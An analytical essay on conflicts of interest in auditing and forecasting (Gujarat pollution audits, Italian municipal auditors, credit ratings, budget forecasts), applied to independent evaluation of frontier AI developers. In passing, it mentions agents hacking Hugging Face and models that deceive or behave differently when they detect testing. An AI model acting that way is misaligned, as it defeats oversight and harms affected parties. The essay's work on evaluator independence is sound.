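Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so the user of the report controlled the checker. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

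*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed the audit system for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges that never audited plants of this kind repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

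Late in the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that back-checks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than back-checks found a reading within the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

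"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but back-checks found that only 41% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance across all pollutants by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The difference in reporting is therefore probably not explained just by the lottery bringing in more honest auditors.

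The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL is a research network to which the four economists belong. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group affect it strongly, but the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

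Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of those where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

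Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The changes may also depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent their readings. Plants would go on hiring lenient auditors if there were no lottery, and if the fee were low, auditors could not afford to take the samples even with a lottery.

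Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. This timing suggests that accuracy pay helped separately from the system's other changes, but the evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise when that pay began.

In 2015 Gujarat adopted software that assigns auditors at random, and plants now pay a fixed fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since required random assignment nationwide, but left how much auditors are paid, and how, to later guidelines. The trial tested random assignment only as part of a package, so it cannot show how well random assignment would work without the other changes.

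### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of how auditors are assigned. Every municipality must have a budget auditor, and until 2012 the mayor's majority on the council chose that person. The government then began drawing names by lot from a public list, without changing the rules on pay.

Municipalities switched only when their current auditor's three-year term ended, so the date depended on earlier appointments unrelated to the reform. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used this to compare municipalities that had switched with those still waiting, in a sample of 5,603. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, 57% received a second term and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, each figure was about 1% or less.

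Municipalities with an auditor chosen by lot increased their net budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They collected over 20% more from the local property tax, mostly by identifying more taxable property, and did not cut spending. The effects were larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. This supports the idea that auditors had been lenient partly to keep their jobs.

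The results show that municipal finances improved in the way the national government wanted, but they do not directly measure whether the auditors' reports became more accurate. Vannutelli found larger effects where the auditors had more expertise, so a lottery that replaced a knowledgeable insider with a poorly qualified outsider could lose some of the benefit. The reform was partly reversed in December 2019, when large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

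In a laboratory experiment, Pensamiento and Valdés (*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*) separated the effect of being chosen by a firm from the effect of being paid by it. Participants playing auditors judged a firm's treatment of its workers and other social practices from imperfect evidence. They were more lenient when the firm had both chosen and paid them, especially if the evidence looked bad, but not when it had only paid them. Auditors the firm had chosen did not think better of its practices than other auditors did, so Pensamiento and Valdés suspect that they were returning a favour rather than deceiving themselves. Payment could still matter much more to an auditor who depends on one client for years of income.

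An auditor with a conflict of interest can still be better than no auditor. In *Watchdogs or Accomplices?*, Choudhary and Gupta (2025) studied changes in the revenue level at which Indian firms must have a third-party audit, and estimated that these audits can raise tax payments by around 45% on average.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A better rating lets the issuer, the company that sells a bond, borrow more cheaply. The two main American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), originally charged the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974, so for four years only Moody's depended on issuers for its fees.

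*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P until 1974. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's did not change its fees in 1974, so its ratings serve as a benchmark. If companies had become safer borrowers, both agencies' ratings should have risen.

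S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, enough to lower a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised ratings only where its conflict of interest was greater, for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

The study is good evidence that charging issuers raised ratings, but higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers the more favourable explanation that a company may share more private information with an agency it has hired. After the switch, agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors, and their more optimistic ratings tended to precede higher profits.

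Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency can learn more from its clients and also favour them. Better information does not obviously explain why ratings rose only where the conflict was greater, although companies that paid higher fees may also have shared more information. The main lesson for structural separation is that making checkers independent of users may also leave them with less information. An evaluator therefore needs a right to see the evidence, whether or not the client wants to share it.

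Charging investors also creates conflicts of interest. Some investors want high-yielding bonds, but regulations make it costly for them to hold bonds with low ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade high-yielding bonds, which would suit such customers. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with agencies that charge issuers and found that neither model reliably gave stricter or more accurate ratings. Compared with Egan-Jones, S&P was stricter and more accurate, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

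AI evaluators could face the same problem. An evaluator that stopped taking developers' money and relied entirely on donors who expect a catastrophe would have less reason to please developers but more reason to please those donors.

### Competition among raters

Adding competitors may not keep a single dominant checker from becoming careless. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse as Fitch gained business. The ratings became higher, matched the market's view of risk less closely and predicted defaults less well.

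Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's effect and found no relation between its market share and ratings after controlling for differences between industries. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Evidence from Japan supports the original finding. HKUST (2023) summarises research showing that S&P's ratings of Japanese firms rose, relative to its ratings in other countries, after a local competitor gained American regulatory recognition and weakened S&P's position. These studies give little reason to expect competition to make ratings stricter when the company under review chooses the rater, though they don't prove that competition always harms ratings.

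Competition can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three AI evaluators each have a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that privately hires all three and publishes only the most favourable review has a 49% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.8³), compared with 20% if it hires only one. Requiring developers to announce every review before it begins would remove this advantage without reducing the number of evaluators.

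### Official budget forecasts and Chile's panels

Governments use their own economic forecasts to decide how much they can afford to spend, so they are often both supplier and user. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, found that official forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, especially during booms and at longer horizons. A chart of his results by de Rugy, in *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*, gives the average error in the forecast budget balance as 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead, or $30 billion in a $2 trillion economy.

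Rules against deficits can worsen optimistic bias in official forecasts. In a related paper on Chile, Frankel (2011) reports that the bias was greater among European governments subject to the EU's budget rules. A government that must plan for a small deficit can cut spending, raise taxes or predict faster growth, and predicting faster growth is the least painful option until revenue falls short.

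Chile tried to solve the problem by separating the experts who supply budget estimates from the government that uses them. Its budget rule, introduced in 2000, ties spending to the revenue the government would collect in normal times. The rule requires estimates of the economy's trend output (what it would produce without a boom or a recession) and of the average price of copper, a major source of revenue, over the next ten years. A finance minister could easily inflate either estimate, so independent panels of experts supply both. Members of the copper panel submit separate estimates, and the finance ministry drops the highest and lowest before averaging the rest.

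In a hypothetical case, copper sells for $4 a pound, and the government collects $2 billion in revenue for every dollar of the price, or $8 billion in all. If the panel's long-run price is $3, the government can treat only $6 billion as normal revenue and must save the other $2 billion. A minister who could set the long-run price at $4 could spend all $8 billion.

Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not overly optimistic, even in booms. The government ran surpluses during the 2002–7 expansion, so it could afford to support the economy in the recession that followed. This is encouraging, but Chile is one country, and a government willing to give up control of its forecasts may already have been unusually careful with money. The panels also do not decide how large a deficit the rule permits. Later governments loosened that target several times, and public debt rose from about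 4% of GDP in 2007 to nearly 40% in 2023.

Many other countries have since created fiscal councils, independent bodies that produce or review budget forecasts. In 2014, Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda of the International Monetary Fund found that having a council was not by itself associated with better public finances. The councils that seemed to help had features such as legal independence, a role in forecasting and a strong media presence. A 2019 study by Roel Beetsma, Debrun and others linked councils to more accurate and less optimistic forecasts and to better compliance with budget rules. Neither study assigned councils at random, so some of the apparent benefit may come from other traits of the countries that set up strong councils.

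Independence also does not prevent honest mistakes. In 2010 Britain moved its official forecasts from the Treasury to a new independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which removed a political motive for optimism. For years the office still predicted that productivity growth would soon return to its rate before the financial crisis, and it made a large downward revision only in 2017. Most of the profession had expected the same recovery, so moving the forecasts to an independent body did not remove that assumption.

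### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosure is easier than separation, because the same people keep their roles and readers have to allow for any bias. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how well disclosure works in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from someone who could look more closely.

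Advisers who earned more when the listener's estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when it was too high suggested about $20 if the listener did not know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 if the listener did. Listeners who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than if they had been told nothing. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected listeners to discount their advice, or because they felt that the warning made exaggeration fair.

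In later experiments, disclosure worked better under some conditions. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that it reduced bias when the people receiving advice could also penalise advisers. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who had to disclose a conflict, but could choose to avoid it, usually avoided it and gave better advice. The second finding applies to an evaluator deciding whether to accept a developer's money, but not to a developer's own safety team, which cannot avoid the conflict because it works for the developer.

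Sah, Loewenstein and Cain also found in 2013 that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, since rejecting it would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

Even a reader who feels no such pressure has to guess how large the bias is. In the invented case at the start, the company's team reported a 2.2% risk where neutral choices would have given 7%. A reader who knew the company had made the estimate might double it to be cautious, but the result, 4.4%, would still be under the 5% limit in the company's policy.

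### What AI evaluators could copy

Random assignment and central payment are not specific to pollution auditing. A regulator could collect fees from AI developers and assign evaluators at random, much as some proposals for pooled funding suggest. Evaluators would then gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, but Anthropic still decided whether to allow the assessment. If the laboratory result about chosen auditors applies to AI, an evaluator that refuses a fee may still be subject to the stronger influence, which is the developer's power to choose its evaluator. METR's severe review of Anthropic's staff survey shows that an evaluator can resist this influence, though others might not.

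The small number of qualified evaluators is a greater obstacle. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat trial, and Italy has over 150,000 registered accountants. A lottery among a few AI evaluators, some of whose staff used to work for the developer, would provide much less independence. Each evaluator would also need time to learn how the developer's systems work. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, which would give evaluators more time to do so.

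Better evaluations would also need someone with the power to act on them. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. If nobody can delay the release of a dangerous AI model, an accurate report may inform the public without making the model any safer.

Back-checks require something that a second person can measure. A second team could rerun a random 20% of the tests of a model's abilities on the same version of the model. If the first evaluator had misreported five results, the second team would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of rerunning at least one of those tests. The second team should set up the tests itself. In the case of the twelve biologists, a team that copied the original settings would also have left the search tools off and obtained the same misleading result.

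Short-range forecasts can also be checked later against what happened, and organisers could base part of the forecasters' pay on how accurate they were. For example, an outside team could have compared the answers to Anthropic's staff survey with what the model was able to do three months later.

Forecasters chosen at random and paid from a common fund would have less reason to bias their estimates of extinction risk in anyone's favour. But nobody could measure whether the estimates had become more accurate, because there is no second measurement to check them against, and reciprocal scoring cannot provide one.

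## Separations used and proposed for AI risk assessment

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the outside organisations that review them, much as Gujarat's factories chose their own auditors before the reform. In September 2026, after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, both companies promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can examine its internal systems. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the first four: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

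More than 100 people had by then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a network of evaluation groups. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the forum and chairs it. It later described its own terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which makes a comparison possible:

| Condition in the letter | Transluce's agreement with OpenAI |
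|---|---|
| No ownership by a developer, no other significant business with it, no payment that depends on the findings | No payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |
| Several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints | One of four in the first phase |
| Public findings, with time-limited redactions for sensitive information only | A public report on released models only, in which OpenAI may request redactions |
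| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | A right to take disputes to OpenAI's executives and a board committee |
| The access of a highly privileged employee | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

Transluce acknowledges this access is not comparable to an employee's. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details. The forum's chair accepted less than the forum's minimum within two months, so OpenAI evidently had the stronger bargaining position. Accepting the pilot was still defensible. Refusing might have left Transluce with no inside access, and publishing the terms lets readers see how far they fall short.

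### Who chooses the evaluator

A developer that picks its evaluator has power over it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that experts see this as a threat to evaluators' independence. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are legitimate, but a company could cite a vague confidentiality concern to exclude an effective critic. Requiring OpenAI to explain each rejection to the board committee would make that harder.

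The developer usually chooses the evaluator's task as well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes three purposes for outside assessments. Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests and reasoning. Robustness means testing the same safety claim with methods the evaluator chooses. Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

In the invented case of the twelve biologists, rerunning the laboratory test with the same settings would have repeated its fault, whereas a review of the method or a newly designed test might have revealed it. If the company had hired three more biologists, it would have gained more people to supply estimates but no one to check them, though it could truthfully have announced that outsiders took part.

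Goodfire's work for OpenAI seems closest to supplementation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some findings. This work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check in the same way as METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR sets the priorities for that assessment within agreed limits.

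Researchers would not need a developer's permission to check its models if they could safely do so on their own initiative. They can already test public models, but companies can suspend their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* describes a team that reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies and found that none fully protected outside researchers. The team argued for safe harbours, which are promises not to punish research done in good faith. Safe harbours would remove the developer from the choice of checker completely, but only for what a member of the public can see.

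Field evidence from Italy and Gujarat supports taking the choice of reviewer away from the organisation under review. Nobody has run a comparable test with AI developers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing still relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

### Who pays

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but both accept help in kind. Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models* notes that METR receives computing credits and early access to models. An evaluator that refused the credits would have to raise more money elsewhere or run fewer tests. The credits matter less than a fee would because they can't be used to pay salaries, but a developer could still withdraw them after an unwelcome report.

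Charities have filled much of the gap, which makes evaluators dependent on donors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a common fund instead. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $50 million on spending of $100 billion. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them between companies after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

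This would separate the developer from its checker in two respects, as the Gujarat reform did. A fixed formula would also stop a company from cutting its contribution after a bad report, as long as it could not leave the fund. Koivula and Tlaie wanted an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, but they suggested that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founders and provide the first money. If developers then controlled the fund's board, they would be choosing their evaluators collectively instead of individually. The fund's independence from developers would therefore depend largely on who appointed the non-profit's directors.

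*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a looser arrangement in which companies, governments and donors all support non-profit auditors, and no auditor depends on one funder. If five funders each provided a fifth of the budget, an auditor could lose one and keep 80% of its income. This would protect the auditor less if all five wanted the same answer, or if three were developers that objected to the same finding.

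### Who sees the raw evidence

An independent evaluator who sees only what the developer selects may learn little. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, auditors see more private information and assess the company's risks as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for leading developers and say that nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth.

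Under that scheme, two reports could both give a "low risk" conclusion on different grounds. One might be based on support from the company's documents, and the other on a search by auditors for evidence the company might be hiding. A label would stop readers from mistaking the first for the second, though it would not make either report more accurate.

OpenAI's programme gives its assessors less than the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.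 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Informal messages matter because doubts often disappear from official documents. At the CIA, warnings about Curveball became milder as officials wrote them down and passed them to their superiors. An evaluator who reads only OpenAI's finished safety documents would miss a similar change, but might notice it if they could also read the earlier discussions.

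*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) discusses how to make promised access useful, since even generous access does not guarantee good evidence. Suppose a model behaves deceptively in one of every 1,000 internal tasks. An evaluator who reads 3,000 transcripts chosen at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If the company chooses the transcripts, the evaluator might see no cases, however often the behaviour occurs. Letting the evaluator draw the sample would fix this in a way that reading more transcripts chosen by the company would not.

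A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Apollo would benefit from a rule requiring this, but its argument is sound, because a model that deceives only when it detects no monitoring would pass a purely external test, no matter who ran it.

Developers have reason to limit access. Reuters reports that they fear evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal is to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, but this could discourage staff from speaking candidly. Another is to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but make it harder for one team to compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an example of such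 a comparison. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that a test loses its value if the developer learns the questions in advance and can train a model on them. They want arrangements that protect both evaluators and developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on company premises, or having an AI summarise it for the rest of the team. With the first option, the other auditors must rely on their colleagues' judgement. With the second, someone must also check the summariser, especially if the developer built it.

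### Who controls publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But sources told Reuters in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared revealing trade secrets, and one source said that the information they most wanted to protect was sometimes needed to judge a model's risk.

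OpenAI's written terms seem to have become somewhat less restrictive during 2026. In June, its communications and legal team had to approve all of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. In November, Transluce had editorial control over its report, subject to redactions and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The ban is a serious limit because OpenAI's most capable models may be ones it uses only internally. OpenAI's board committee will receive the unredacted findings, but the public will not see them.

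Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement for six evaluators to work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns by talking to employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an employee revealed that a safety test had failed and Apollo had no other evidence, OpenAI would decide whether Apollo could publish this. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, so readers would at least know that evidence was missing.

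OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing them immediately would help attackers. When evaluators find that a model is too dangerous to release, delaying publication protects the public only if the company also delays the release.

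Cotra argues for publishing the evidence as well as the conclusions. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She thinks outside evaluators should instead work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding ways to test them, and publishing enough for others to reach their own conclusions. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but they would not have to trust their judgement on every hard question.

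She expects three benefits. Companies would learn from one another's safety work, which legal and social barriers make difficult to do in private. Scientists outside the companies could help set standards. Other experts could tell thorough evaluators from lenient ones, which they can't do when an evaluator publishes only the words "low risk".

Confidentiality causes the most trouble for the first benefit Cotra describes. Details of how a company monitors its models could help competitors make theirs safer, but details of how it speeds up its research could help them go faster, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's November assessment. The case for publication is therefore stronger for evidence about safeguards than for evidence about training methods, although describing safeguards can sometimes help an attacker. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some material and will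 lack time to publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

Evaluators who can't publish evidence can still say how much the omission matters. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore treat the redacted report almost like a complete one. Readers could rely less on that trust if a regulator or a second evaluator saw the full version and confirmed METR's statement.

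### Who sets the standard

Several groups have written rules for outside evaluation, and most of these groups have a stake in the result. OpenAI has published its principles for assessors. The Frontier Model Forum describes what its member companies do. The AI Evaluator Forum, which represents evaluators, published its AEF-1 standard in December 2025, with a checklist on which evaluators disclose their terms and conflicts of interest. METR and Transluce have used it.

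*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares AEF-1 with rules in medicine and finds large gaps. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question on whether any evaluator works for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but none on recent jobs or pending offers. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR could correctly answer "No" to the employment question for its November assessment even though one member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic.

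METR disclosed those discussions anyway, so readers could take them into account, but a standard matters most for evaluators who would not volunteer such a fact. Bak-Coleman regards claims that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims, so he is not a neutral critic, but anyone can check his objections against the text of AEF-1. Adding a question about the previous four years would take almost no effort.

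He also points out that AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. This omission matters in cases like Goodfire's, because Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 and OpenAI has now chosen it to work on OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Goodfire also has ties to OpenAI, since Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

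Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Developers and evaluators would then no longer control the standards they work under. But the accreditation rules might favour established evaluators if the people who wrote them came from those evaluators' organisations.

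At least nine people, including staff of METR and Transluce, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. Both documents recommend strong safeguards for evaluators' independence. They agree partly because the same people contributed to both, so the recommendations must be judged on their arguments and on evidence from other fields.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* raises a more basic objection, that evaluators let development continue unless somebody shows that a system is dangerous, when developers should have to show that it is safe. The post quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as admitting that its tests are not comprehensive assessments of safety. The objection is a fair warning that an independent evaluator can answer the wrong question, but it does not apply to every form of outside review. A standard could require the developer to present a case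 for safety and let an evaluator reject it as insufficient, without having to prove any danger.

### What governments require and add

California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report what part outside evaluators played in assessing each new model. The law lets developers decide whether to use outside evaluators, though disclosure makes it easier to notice when a company has avoided outside review. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

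In September, sponsors of the frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on developers to agree on a framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They asked the companies to do this voluntarily because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

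The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Companies that sign it commit to outside evaluation of their most capable models in many circumstances, though not, for example, when they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A developer could therefore decide that a few days with a restricted version of a model is enough. Charnock and colleagues propose defined levels of access that a regulator could enforce.

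In the United States, an August commentary in Fortune (2026) supported a bill called the FRONTIER Act, under which outside experts would judge whether AI developers' safety frameworks kept catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The commentary argued that the bill would create a market for independent verification and so draw expertise out of the developers. However, the market could reproduce the problem with credit ratings if each developer could choose its own verifier.

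Government institutes avoid one conflict of interest because taxpayers fund them. Unlike developers and non-profits, they may also have classified knowledge about weapons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tech Policy Press accepts that the center's tests may be rigorous but argues that they are not free of industry influence, and that they focus on national security and neglect other public concerns.

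Secrecy is a separate problem. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that under the White House's voluntary framework the public will not learn the criteria, the evaluators' identities or the reasons for any result. Some of this secrecy is justified, since publishing a test for bioweapons knowledge could be dangerous. But withholding the evaluators' names prevents outsiders from checking for conflicts of interest.

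### Shared funders and careers

An evaluator can meet every formal condition for independence and still share friends, donors and former employers with the people under review. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how people move between the organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Page Hedley, for example, who heads the evaluation group Guidelight, previously advised the AI developer OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme of the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute.

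*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which carried out the investigation, replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. If nobody had discussed the appointment earlier, that answers the concern about the finished investigation, but not about METR's new assessments of OpenAI. METR should say whether the investigator is taking part in those.

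Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the UN's AI panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. This is one outlet's allegation, and a link to a donor would not show that the donor had influenced the panel's findings. Showing influence would require the members' declarations of interest, their replies, and a comparison of the panel's conclusions with those of experts who lack such ties. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports broader questions about the evaluation field's independence and doubts about the state of its science.

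These ties could bias evaluators in opposite directions. Evaluators who hope to work for a developer have a reason to be lenient, while those who depend on worried donors may have a reason to be severe, and the two biases will not reliably cancel out. Shared careers can also cause errors unrelated to self-interest, which a rule about money would not prevent. For example, people who learned to test models in the same place may all overlook the same fault.

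### Checkers who know enough

Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from leading developers are well suited to judging what models can do, which is the main objection to strict separation. An evaluator who has never trained a large model may not know which records to ask for, and banning everyone with a recent tie to a developer could leave mostly evaluators without that experience.

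As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. A longer period gives more protection, but the field changes monthly, so it also makes a former employee's knowledge less useful. They also suggest that audit organisations form consortia so that no single one needs every kind of expertise.

Mixed teams may offer a better compromise. American cardiology associations, as Bak-Coleman describes, let a panel member with a relevant commercial tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI audit could use the same rule. Suppose former insiders find 80% of the serious faults in a safety case but report only 60% of those they find, while outsiders find 40% and report 95%. These are the shares of all serious faults that would reach the public:

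| Team | Calculation | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|
| Former insiders alone | 0.8 × 0.6 | 48% |
| Outsiders alone | 0.4 × 0.95 | 38% |
| Insiders search, outsiders decide what to report | 0.8 × 0.95 | 76% |
| The same, but insiders pass on only 70% of what they find | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 | 53% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the objection can be correct about outsiders working alone and still not justify leaving the verdict to insiders. The last row omits faults the outsiders find themselves, so it slightly understates the benefit. A mixed team fails if the outsiders understand too little to question the insiders, as happened when a CIA official deferred to the analyst who knew Curveball's reports best.

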